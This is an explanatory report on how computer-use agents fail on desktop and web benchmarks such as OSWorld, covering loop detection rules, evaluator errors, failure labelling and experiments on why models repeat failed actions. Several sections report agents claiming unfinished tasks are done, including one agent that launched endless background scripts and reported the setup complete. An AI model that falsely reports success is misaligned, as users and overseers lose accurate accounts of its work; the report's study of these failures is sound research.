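# Loops, false completion and lost context in computer-use agents

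## How computer-use agents work and how their failures are counted

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file, and the agent carries it out. The agent receives a picture of the screen and responds with a mouse click, a key press or typed text. Desktop agents work across a whole operating system, web agents work inside a browser, and phone agents use taps and swipes.

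Computer-use agents have improved quickly since 2024, but they still fail in recognisable ways. An agent may loop, repeating actions or returning to the same screens without making progress. It may continue as if an action had worked when the screen shows that it did not (outcome blindness), or report that an unfinished task is done (false completion). It may also drop a requirement that the user stated at the start (constraint neglect). Researchers usually attribute these failures to limited memory, a weak ability to predict what an action will do, or training that rewards only the final result. Testing these explanations requires knowing how an agent runs and how its failures are identified.

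### One step of an agent

An agent works in a cycle. A program takes a screenshot and passes it to the model together with the task. The model writes some reasoning about what is on the screen and what to do next, then outputs an action, for instance a left click at particular coordinates. The program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, write one pass through it as

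$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal. The observation $o_t$ is what the model receives at step $t$, usually a screenshot and sometimes also an accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen. The memory $m_t$ is the earlier material the model can still use, such as past screenshots, past actions or a summary of them. The policy $\pi$ is the model, which gives each possible action a probability. The sign $\sim$ means that the action $a_t$ is drawn from those probabilities, so two runs of the same task can go differently.

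The formula leaves out the computer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the most widely used desktop benchmark, includes it by treating the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer has a full state $s_t$, and an action $a_t$ changes it to $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. The agent receives only $o_{t+1}$, a screenshot that shows part of $s_{t+1}$.

A screenshot leaves out much of what matters to a task. A document can look almost the same before and after saving, although the file on the disk has changed. A menu hides its options until someone opens it, and *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a feasible goal can appear impossible until the agent finds the right sub-menu. Programs also work in the background. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes cloud machines on which the office program LibreOffice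 took a minute to open at first launch. A screenshot taken during that minute may look the same as one taken after a click that missed the icon, so the agent may not be able to tell from a single screenshot whether to wait or click again.

### From a task to a score

The research organisation Epoch AI gives an example of a task in its review of OSWorld: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent starts with a presentation already open in LibreOffice on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset for every attempt. It might click the second-to-last slide in the side panel, hold Shift and click the last one, then right-click and choose the command to duplicate them. After each action it would receive a new screenshot.

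The harness is the program around the model. It builds the prompt, keeps the history, executes the actions and enforces the limits. In the original OSWorld harness, built by Xie and colleagues, the model answered with short pieces of Python code that controlled the mouse and keyboard. Such code can contain a for-loop, so one step may include many key presses, and step counts from different harnesses are not strictly comparable. The OSWorld harness gave the model only the three most recent observations and actions, and it ended an attempt after 15 steps, a limit known as the step budget.

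An agent can also end the attempt itself. OSWorld adds three actions to clicks and keystrokes: WAIT, FAIL (the agent judges the task impossible) and DONE (the agent judges it finished). DONE is a completion claim, and an agent can make it even when the work is wrong. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found that 64 of their agent's 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success.

The benchmark scores each attempt with an evaluator, which checks the final state. After the attempt, the harness may save open files or reopen an application so that the result is readable. A "getter" function then retrieves the relevant item, and a second function compares it with what the task requires. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script reads the browser's cookie data and checks that Amazon's entries are gone. For the slides, the obvious check is to compare the saved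 presentation with a correct copy. An agent loses no marks for reaching the right state through an odd series of actions. If a task is actually impossible, FAIL is the correct answer and earns full marks.

OSWorld scores run from 0 to 1, and some tasks give partial credit, so a benchmark average can be higher than the share of tasks that an agent fully completes. Kumar and colleagues report that their system had a mean score of 82.9 and fully solved 290 of 361 tasks, or 80.3%.

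### OSWorld and where scores stand

OSWorld appeared in April 2024 with 369 tasks on the Linux system Ubuntu. They cover office programs, a browser, email, image editing, a code editor and the operating system itself, and 101 of them need more than one application. Thirty are impossible by design. Most evaluations now use 361 tasks, leaving out eight that need Google Drive accounts. Most of the tasks are short. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which the median task takes six actions and only about 12% need more than 20.

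Computer science students unfamiliar with the software completed 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. The best model at the time completed 12.24%.

XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, released a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, after about ten people had spent roughly two months working on some 300 reported problems. The best system then scored 60.76%. The later rows below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results as of 7 August 2026.

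| System | Date of result | Step budget | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with accessibility tree (original OSWorld) | April 2024 | 15 | 12.2% |
| CoACT-1 (agent framework) | August 2025 | 150 | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 15 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 50 | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 100 | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 100 | 83.4% |
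| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 100 | 86.0% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent (agent framework) | July 2026 | 100 | 90.2% |

Steel.dev, whose leaderboard mixes verified and self-reported results, also lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%, a score Alibaba reported itself. Because top scores have so little room left to rise, developers have begun to report results on a successor, OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% on that benchmark under strict scoring, with tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified.

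The step budget accounts for some of the differences in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points when its budget rose from 15 steps to 100. But more steps do not always help. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% with 50 steps and 41.4% with 100, although each figure comes from a single run and the gap may be noise. The harness also affects scores. Qwen3.7-plus scored 73.3 in its vendor's harness and 82.9 when Kumar and colleagues put it in a pipeline that first checks whether the task is feasible and then writes a plan.

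Recent papers compare agents with a human score of 72.4%. That score dates from 2024 and comes from students who were new to the software and worked on tasks that XLANG Lab had not yet repaired, so it doesn't measure what a practised user can do.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task and judged that about 10% contain serious errors, which it considers a normal rate for AI benchmarks. Some of these errors cause correct work to be recorded as a failure, for example when the evaluator is too strict. One task asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the script also requires pick-up and drop-off at noon, which the user never mentioned. In another task, the stored answer to a calculation appears to be wrong.

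Other evaluators pass work that should fail. In one task, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The evaluator checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

About 10% of tasks depend on live websites, so they can change when a site redesigns its pages or blocks automated visitors. Instructions can also be ambiguous. One task asks the agent to "align the first textbox" on a slide, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers found this ambiguous, while the other thought it more clearly meant the text, which is the intended reading. An agent that picks the other reasonable reading fails, even if it operates the software without a mistake.

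These errors matter more as scores rise. When the best agent failed 88% of tasks, a 10% error rate made little difference to the results. Claude Fable 5 now fails about 14%, and faulty tasks could account for a large part of that. They cannot simply account for all of it, because lax evaluators raise scores and the maintainers have kept correcting tasks. But a strong model's few remaining failures are not good evidence about its memory or reasoning until someone has checked the tasks.

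Epoch AI reports that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that a further 30% let an agent replace much of the clicking with scripts. An agent that edits a spreadsheet through Python has fewer chances to misread a screen or click a button that does nothing, so a rising OSWorld score may partly reflect agents using the interface less.

### Labelling a failure

An evaluator gives one verdict on a whole attempt. Wang and colleagues note that an agent can receive zero whether it fails at the first of ten subgoals or the ninth. To count loops or missed outcomes, researchers have to label what happened inside the trajectory, the full record of an attempt, using fixed rules, human annotators, or another AI model as judge.

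Fixed rules are inexpensive to run and give the same answer every time. They work well for false completion, because the rule needs only a completion claim and a failing score, though it repeats the evaluator's mistakes. Other behaviour is harder to detect. Kumar and colleagues searched their agent's reasoning for sixteen patterns of wording, such as "not working" and "going in circles". The patterns appeared in 59 of 71 failed runs but also in 131 of 290 successful ones, so more than two thirds of the matching runs had succeeded. Rules about actions have similar weaknesses. A rule that counts identical actions will flag an agent scrolling down a long page and miss one that clicks an unresponsive button at slightly different coordinates each time.

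Human annotators can take the situation into account. *CUADebug*, an anonymous conference submission, used human labels to identify its largest family of failures. Six trained researchers studied 184 failed OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5. For each run, they confirmed the final failure, then worked backwards to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. They recorded that step, a label, the evidence, a correction and their confidence. At least two annotators reviewed each run, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

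They attributed 110 of the failures to reasoning and control, 36 to perception, 25 to grounding and interaction (the right intention, but the wrong target or the wrong kind of click) and 13 to external causes. These four families divide into 29 subtypes. Reasoning and control includes redundant strategies, misread outcomes, misjudged progress, lost context and violated constraints, which cover most of the failures this report discusses. External causes include slow software and step limits as well as faulty tasks. All 13 external cases came from the 125 Claude runs, about one in ten of those runs.

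Annotators were instructed to find the earliest mistake in each run. In one run, the task was to total some monthly sales and draw a line chart. At step 21 the agent reasoned that the chart type "Points and Lines" was already selected, while the screenshot showed "Points Only". It continued through the remaining dialogs and produced a chart without lines. Two annotators independently chose step 21 and labelled it a recognition error. Because each run has only one label, the 110 cases leave out later mistakes and will understate behaviour that tends to come late, such as false completion.

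There are two more reasons to be cautious about these labels. The annotation tool showed a model's proposed diagnosis alongside the run, which may have swayed the annotators towards it. The categories are also a matter of choice. *CUADebug* had Gemini 2.5 Pro build its own list of categories from the failed runs four times, with the runs in a different order each time, and no two lists shared a subtype name.

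People can still agree closely when the questions are narrow. Wang and colleagues collected 67,264 labels on 305 longer tasks, which took more than 5,000 hours. Annotators and reviewers first labelled each run independently. They marked which subgoal a step aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Their agreement was 0.940 for completion and 0.869 for progress on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

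A model judge does the same job for a few hundred dollars, but its accuracy depends heavily on the question. The table below gives macro-F1 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort. Macro-F1 has a maximum of 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Question about a step | Model judge | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
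| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge comes close to human annotators on completion, so it is reasonable to use it for checking finished work. It is much weaker on progress, which makes it less reliable for detecting loops, since a loop is by definition activity without progress. It also marks too few cases as infeasible, 5.1% compared with the annotators' 15.3%, so it will sometimes treat an agent at a dead end as if its goal were still achievable.

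Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. In *CUADebug*, Gemini 2.5 Pro read complete records of failed Claude runs and matched the annotators on both the failure subtype and the exact step in 11.2% of cases. This rose to 19.6% when it had a tool for inspecting the screenshots before and after each action. With or without the tool, it named the right broad family of failure in about half the runs.

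## What counts as a loop and how often agents loop

A loop is a repetition of actions or screens that brings the task no closer to completion. Software can detect repetition by comparing entries in the trajectory, but a lack of progress is harder to establish, even for a model judge. Most studies therefore count some form of repetition as a loop. The form differs between studies, so the same run can be counted as a loop in one and not in another.

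### Four detection rules

The simplest definitions of a loop are based only on the agent's actions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) counts an agent as repeating itself when it calls the same tool with identical arguments for three or more consecutive turns. *ProBench* (2025), a benchmark for phone agents, stops an attempt and marks it as failed after five identical operations in a row. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a study of a model solving a mechanical puzzle, defines a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in a trial.

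*VLAA-GUI* (2026), a framework for agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares screens as well. It counts

$$n_t^a = \left|\{\, i \in [t-1,\, t] : a_i = a_t \ \text{and}\ o_{i+1} \approx o_i \,\}\right|$$

where $\approx$ means that two screens look nearly the same. The framework intervenes when the count reaches 2, which happens when the agent performs the same action twice running and the screen changes neither time.

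Suppose an agent alternates between opening a menu and scrolling, eight times each. Scrolling closes the menu, so the screen alternates too. The agent never repeats an action immediately, so it never makes three identical calls or five identical operations in a row. Each action visibly changes the screen, so $n_t^a$ stays at zero. Only the recurring-sequence rule fires, because steps 5 to 8 repeat the "open, scroll, open, scroll" of steps 1 to 4. *VLAA-GUI* also has a counter for recurring screens, but it requires the last three screens to match, and here at most two do. The framework would have to rely on its last resort, an outside model that reads the recent trajectory.

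Two papers report agents caught in this kind of loop. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials-science software, describes an agent that had to import a file from a subfolder. It alternated between clicking two neighbouring entries in the dialog's side panel until the step budget ran out, and never entered the subfolder. *AndroidDaily* (2026) describes a phone agent that moved to a new view, returned to the old one by mistake, and repeated the same path until the attempt timed out.

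The table applies the four rules to the menu example and to four other simple runs.

| What the agent does | A loop? | Three identical calls | Five identical operations | Recurring sequence | No visible change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternates between opening a menu and scrolling | Yes | No | No | Fires | No |
| Clicks a frozen button six times | Yes | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
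| Waits six steps for a program to open | No | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Scrolls down a long page in six equal steps | No | Fires | Fires | Fires | No |
| Copies ten values between two windows with the same shortcuts | No | No | No | Fires | No |

### Repetition that is not a loop

The menu example and the copying task produce the same row of results, although one is a loop and the other is useful work. To tell them apart, a rule has to look at actions and their results together. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, do this for agents that call tools through text. They label a step as looping if

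$$(a_t,\, o_{t+1}) = (a_i,\, o_{i+1}) \quad \text{for some } i < t$$

meaning that the agent has made the same call before and received the same result. By this rule the menu example is a loop from its third step. The copying task is not, because each pass leaves another value in the destination window.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) also counts pairs of states and actions, because a repeated action can be useful once the state has changed. It compares states using fields such as the agent's location and inventory, and leaves out the step number and the growing history, which change even in a loop. Screenshots can also contain details that change during a loop, such as a clock or a blinking cursor. An exact comparison of screenshots would therefore miss loops, but a loose one could overlook a small change that matters.

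Even these rules can misclassify waiting as a loop. An agent may correctly repeat the same action on the same screen for a minute while LibreOffice opens. A retry can also be justified, for instance when the first click came before the page had loaded. *Coati* (2026), a system for phone agents, checks the screen after each action and counts consecutive failed attempts at the current action. It has to stop actions that keep failing on the same target, but a rule that stops them too early will end tasks that are still progressing.

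*The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) prompts a model judge to count a repeated action as meaningless only if the environment has already returned negative feedback and the action does not advance the task. The study used text-based environments, which can return an explicit message that a drawer is empty, while graphical programs often give no such message.

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) first applies a rule that flags repeated actions and cycles of two to four actions, so it would catch the menu example. Because the rule also flags legitimate repetition, *CANDID* then uses the agent's own model to judge whether the run is really stuck. The reliability of this second check depends on the model, and Lee and Choi describe small agents as poor judges of their own progress. They add that the rule may miss longer or irregular cycles.

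An agent can also waste steps without repeating anything. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) measures this against a minimal human sequence of actions for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks. Two computer science students wrote the sequences, working mostly from the forum answers and other sources behind the tasks. They checked each other's sequences and performed each one on the virtual machine to confirm that it passed the evaluator. The leading agents of 2025 took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

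Those multiples depend on what counts as a step. Spreadsheet tasks needed 13.6 actions on average, but only 5.9 groups of actions that a person could perform without looking at the screen again, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter. An agent that takes a screenshot after every action looks inefficient compared with the grouped count, even if it makes no mistakes. The efficiency score also compares step counts only on tasks that an agent completed. Those runs may include brief loops, but none that prevented success.

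### A loop caused by the screenshot tool

Some loops begin outside the model. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents one in computer_use_ootb, an open-source desktop agent. The agent had to choose an option from a dropdown menu labelled "Numbers Covered". When it clicked the menu open, the program took a screenshot to show the model the options, but taking the screenshot closed the menu. The agent saw a closed menu in the screenshot and clicked it again, and the cycle continued indefinitely.

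The evidence the model received indicated that each click had failed. A model that remembered all its earlier clicks might have tried the keyboard instead, but it still couldn't have seen the menu options. The software didn't check whether the menu was open or detect repeated actions.

Whether a detection rule catches this loop depends on what the harness records as an action. If it records only clicks, the log shows the same action repeated on the same screen, and all four rules detect the loop. If it also records each screenshot as an action, clicks and screenshots alternate, and a rule that requires identical calls in a row misses the loop.

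Shao and colleagues found that agents made related mistakes in other programs. One agent opened Firefox but never checked whether it had loaded, and another kept typing into a field that had stopped responding. A web agent that met a CAPTCHA kept taking pointless actions until it ran out of steps. Faulty apps can also lead agents to repeat useless actions. *GUITester* (2026), which tasked phone agents with finding defects in apps, reports that two of them repeatedly tapped unresponsive elements until the harness marked the task as failed.

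To build their collection, Shao and colleagues chose 40 open-source agent programs from GitHub and gathered about 2,000 issue reports. Keyword filters, a GPT-4o classifier and manual review reduced these to 208 candidates. For closed issues, they relied on the developers' discussions and fixes. For open issues, they wrote 62 tasks and ran each 20 times. This confirmed 99 defects. They then searched the other 39 programs for each defect and reproduced the matches, which brought the total to 335.

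They assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which the software went wrong. The largest share, 104 failures or 31.0%, fell in reasoning and planning, where the program accepts the model's next step without the necessary guard. Besides loops, this stage includes tool outputs too large for the model's context and security barriers such as the CAPTCHA. Missing progress checks, the fault behind the dropdown loop, affected 26 programs with an average of 3.08 cases each, which works out to about 80 failures, or 24% of the collection.

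The collection counts defects in software, so neither percentage is the chance that a run will loop. Searching every program for each known defect also favours defects that are easy to recognise in other programs. The study looked only for faults in the tools, so it can't show what proportion of all loops the tools cause. It does show that progress checks are often missing, since 65% of the programs lacked at least one.

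### Reported rates

Lee and Choi ran three open models on OSWorld and measured how often a step repeated the one before it. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports the share of repeated actions on WebArena, a benchmark built from realistic websites. It compares the standard WebArena agent with one that writes its whole plan in advance. The table also includes results from Chen and colleagues and from the joint testing exercise, whose agents used text-based tools.

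| Agent | What the figure counts | Rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, desktop | Steps that repeat the preceding action | 32.1% | Lee and Choi |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, desktop | Steps that repeat the preceding action | 29.8% | Lee and Choi |
| OpenCUA-7B, desktop | Steps that repeat the preceding action | 7.1% | Lee and Choi |
| Standard WebArena agent, web | Repeated actions | 21% | *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* |
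| Agent with a full plan, web | Repeated actions | 19% | *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* |
| Qwen3-8B with full history, text tools | Runs with at least one repeated call and result | 29.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Model E, text tools | Runs with three identical calls in a row | 28.9% | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Model F, text tools | Runs with three identical calls in a row | 12.4% | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

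Several of these figures are close to 30%, but they measure different things. Lee and Choi's figures are shares of steps, including harmless cases such as scrolling twice. Model E's figure is a share of runs, and a run counts if it has even one streak of three calls.

The harness also limits how much repetition the study can record, because the WebArena agents stop if they repeat an action more than three times on the same observation.

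The desktop figures come from open models that perform well below the best agents. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B completed about 35% of OSWorld tasks in Lee and Choi's tests, less than half the best agents' current scores on OSWorld-Verified. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often the strongest current agents loop.

Models E and F, two open models that the joint exercise did not name, attempted capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. They ran Bash commands and Python code and did not operate a screen. Model E repeated tool calls more than twice as often as Model F, yet it tended to solve more tasks. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, compared with fewer than 10% for Model E.

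A low loop rate can simply mean that an agent stops early. In Lee and Choi's results, OpenCUA-7B repeated itself least but also scored lowest, at 27.2% with a 50-step budget, because it more often declared unfinished tasks complete.

Counting identical calls can also understate how stuck an agent is, because the agent may keep returning to a failed plan while changing the command just enough to avoid an exact match. The joint exercise compared the wording of consecutive reasoning steps and flagged pairs that were more than 75% similar. Such pairs appeared in 55.3% of Model E's runs and 3.6% of Model F's. In one run, Model E said two turns in a row, in almost the same words, that it was giving up.

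Runs that loop fail more often. Chen and colleagues tested six Qwen3 and Gemini models on text-based tasks, with a harness that shortened the history as it grew. On average, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Loops may not have caused all of the difference, because hard tasks may produce both loops and failures. In the joint exercise, a model that scanned the transcripts found repetitive actions much more often on hard tasks than on easy ones.

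### Loops in deployed agents

The GitHub reports behind the dropdown case come from software that people were using, so they are the closest evidence here on deployed screen-operating agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of agent, which ran continuously on isolated virtual machines in the cloud and had email, file access, a command line and Discord accounts. Researchers tested these agents for two weeks.

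The researchers became interested in loops after a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting more replies every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a loop deliberately. They asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. When they asked it to both update and monitor the same file, it started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.

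The longest exchange began when a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages and ask a follow-up question each time. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, a modest amount of computing for that period. The agents were following their instructions, and they also designed a protocol for working together. No one had given them an endpoint, so there was no finished state to measure progress against. A rule based on identical actions would also have trouble detecting such an exchange, because the agents kept writing new messages.

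## Why a model repeats an action that has just failed

The dropdown loop in computer_use_ootb began because a faulty tool hid the evidence that a click had worked. Models also repeat an action when they have accurate evidence that it failed. Sometimes the way the harness picks an action from the model's probabilities is enough to explain the repetition. In other cases, the record of a failed attempt makes another attempt more likely, or the model cannot identify a better action and falls back on an easy one.

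### The same input gives the same action

A language model writes an action one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible token a probability at each position. The program running the model can pick tokens at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The model is then a deterministic policy, so the same goal, screenshot and memory lead to the same action every time.

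Suppose a dialog has two buttons, A and B. Sometimes only A closes it and sometimes only B does, but the screen looks the same in both cases and the wrong button has no effect. An agent receives only the current screenshot and always chooses A. Whenever the dialog needs B, that agent will click A until its step budget runs out. An agent that chooses at random has an even chance on every try, so the average number of tries is

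$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2$$

and it has about a 97% chance of closing the dialog within five.

Randomness helps less when the probabilities are uneven. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9, an agent that samples needs ten tries on average to click B. Memory works better than either approach, because an agent that remembers its last click can switch to the other button and never needs more than two tries.

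Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, gave a general analysis of policies without memory, which choose an action from the current observation alone. When an agent can see the full state, some fixed rule is always at least as good as any random one. This no longer holds when two states look alike. In their example, each of two actions earns a reward $R$ in one state and loses $R$ in the other, and a correct action moves the system to the other state. Any fixed choice therefore earns $R$ at most once and loses $R$ at every later step, while a random choice averages zero reward. Since $R$ can be any size, the random policy can beat the best fixed one by any margin.

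Choosing at random still works much worse than knowing the state. In the same example, an agent that saw the true state would earn $R$ every time. An agent that alternated between the two actions would lose $R$ at most once, but Singh and colleagues point out that alternating requires some memory.

Computer-use agents remember earlier steps, so a greedy agent is certain to repeat a failed action only when its whole input recurs, including that memory. This can happen if the memory is short, as in the original OSWorld harness, where the agent remembered three steps. If a greedy agent clicked the same unresponsive button until all three remembered steps were identical, its next input would match the last one exactly. The loop could then end only if the screen changed by itself or the agent ran out of steps.

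With a longer history, each failed attempt adds an entry to the model's input. That entry can discourage another attempt if the model uses it, but Chen and colleagues found that most agents only partly use the record of past actions to avoid repeating them.

### How a record of failure can encourage repetition

Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them. Some of a model's internal components, called induction heads, match the current words to an earlier passage and copy what followed. Xu and colleagues showed in 2022 that each further copy of a sentence in the context raises the chance that the model will write it again, as Gumaan (2026) recounts in *Feedback That Backfires*.

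*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a similar tendency in agents. Models attend strongly to their own earlier responses and imitate them as if they were worked examples. In the same state, a model imitates itself more when the context is longer. A long history therefore gives an agent more feedback to learn from, but also more of its own behaviour to copy.

Agent transcripts differ from ordinary text because they usually include a message that the action failed. Gumaan measured whether that message is enough to counteract the copying, using a quantity called corrective gain:

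$$G = \ell_{\text{before}} - \ell_{\text{failed}}$$

Both terms are log-probabilities of the model writing the same failing action. The first is measured with the context before the attempt, and the second after the harness has added the action and its error message to the transcript. $G$ is positive if recording the failure has made the action less likely, and negative if it has made it more likely.

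The record adds the wording of the failed action to the context, along with the information that it failed. To separate the two effects, Gumaan wrote a second version of each transcript with a neutral message, which acknowledged the call without reporting whether it had worked. Writing $\ell_{\text{neutral}}$ for the log-probability of the failed action in this version,

$$-G = \underbrace{(\ell_{\text{neutral}} - \ell_{\text{before}})}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{(\ell_{\text{failed}} - \ell_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{meaning}}$$

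The copying term is the effect of having the action in the transcript at all, and the meaning term is the effect of marking it as a failure. If models understood and used the error message, the meaning term would be strongly negative. A third version of the transcript falsely reported that the same call had succeeded. It tested whether the reported outcome affected the model's behavior and whether the results depended on which neutral message was used.

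Gumaan tested six instruction-tuned text models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The main setting was a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding contacts and writing files. Three of the models also tried to repair short Python programs, with real error messages from the interpreter. Gumaan created the failed actions by making small, fixed changes to correct ones, such as leaving out an argument or making a tool's name plural, so every model faced the same failures. Gumaan computed the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. The versions of a transcript differed only in how they recorded the attempt, so for these models, that change caused any difference in the probabilities.

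Corrective gain was negative for all six. On tool calls it averaged −17.38 nats (units of natural logarithm), or about −1.03 nats per token. A change of that size multiplies a typical token's probability by about 2.8. The per-token figure was similar for program repair, although the actions there were much longer.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong calls. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its wording with the failed one, but its probability rose much less.

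A higher probability does not always change what an agent does. Under greedy decoding, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The smallest model did so in 43% of cases after the failure, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

The wording of the failed call accounted for 83% of the effect on tool calls. The meaning term was slightly positive for tool calls, perhaps because an error message tends to name the tool and the faulty argument again. It was slightly negative in program repair, so error messages did discourage repeating the failed program a little, but copying had a much larger effect. Changing the reported outcome from success to failure never lowered the log-probability of repeating a tool call by more than about half a nat, and slightly raised it for most models.

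Further tests on two of the models changed the record in other ways. A longer error message with a hint about the correct arguments made no measurable difference. Recording the same failure twice instead of once raised the log-probability of another repeat by 3.33 nats, and recording it three times raised it by 4.03. This is the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues described, and it occurred even though every attempt included an explicit error message.

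### Deleting, describing or blocking the failed call

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The runs differed in how the harness handled failed calls.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the call and its error message (standard) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
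| Keep both and instruct the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Delete the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keep the call but block the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replace the call and block it | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the attempt was the worst option because it restored the context that had produced the failure. A greedy model given the same context writes the same call, as the two-button example illustrates. The 80% repeat rate is close to the highest possible in six steps. If the first step succeeds and the same call fails at each of the other five, four of the five failures are repeats.

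This result conflicts with Yang's (2026) advice, which Gumaan also discusses, to clear a failed attempt from the context before retrying. The two can be reconciled if decoding is random, because the model then samples a new response from a clean context, with no failed wording to copy. Gumaan limits the finding against deletion to deterministic decoding, although a model run at a low temperature would have a weaker version of the same problem.

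A harness can replace the text of the failed call with a note explaining the error, for example that the first attempt to create an event failed because an argument was badly formatted. In the probability tests, this removed 76% of the effect that made repetition more likely. A note saying only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, which suggests that the benefit came from leaving out the call and not from describing the error. In the free runs, repetition fell from 31% to 16%, but this difference could be due to chance.

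During decoding, the harness blocks only the last token that would complete a failed call, so the model can still write a corrected call that begins the same way. Repetition fell to 8%, but the model did not solve more tasks. In one run with the standard harness, the model made the same faulty file-writing call five times in a row. With blocking, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

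The instruction not to repeat, by contrast, helped the model solve four more tasks, but its effect on repetition could have been due to chance, and it had no measurable effect in the probability tests. Gumaan doesn't explain the extra successes. Reducing repetition did not lead to more success partly because the model was so weak. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose where the harness expected a tool call, and changing the history does not fix that.

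The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading computer-use agent. Within each model family, the effect was smaller in larger models. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. The experiments also used text actions and no screenshots. When a click does nothing, an agent often receives no error message, only another screenshot like the last one. The closest match in Gumaan's experiments is the neutral condition, in which nothing counteracts copying.

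### Whether larger models do the same

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect in much larger text models. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The prompt supplied the method and all the facts, so the task tested only whether the model could keep carrying out simple steps.

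The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so a wrong total from an earlier turn did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters. These models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so the length of the history could not explain the decline.

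The experiment shows that past mistakes cause later ones in large models, but not that these models repeat failed actions, because a new arithmetic mistake need not be the same as an old one and the model gets no feedback that an answer was wrong.

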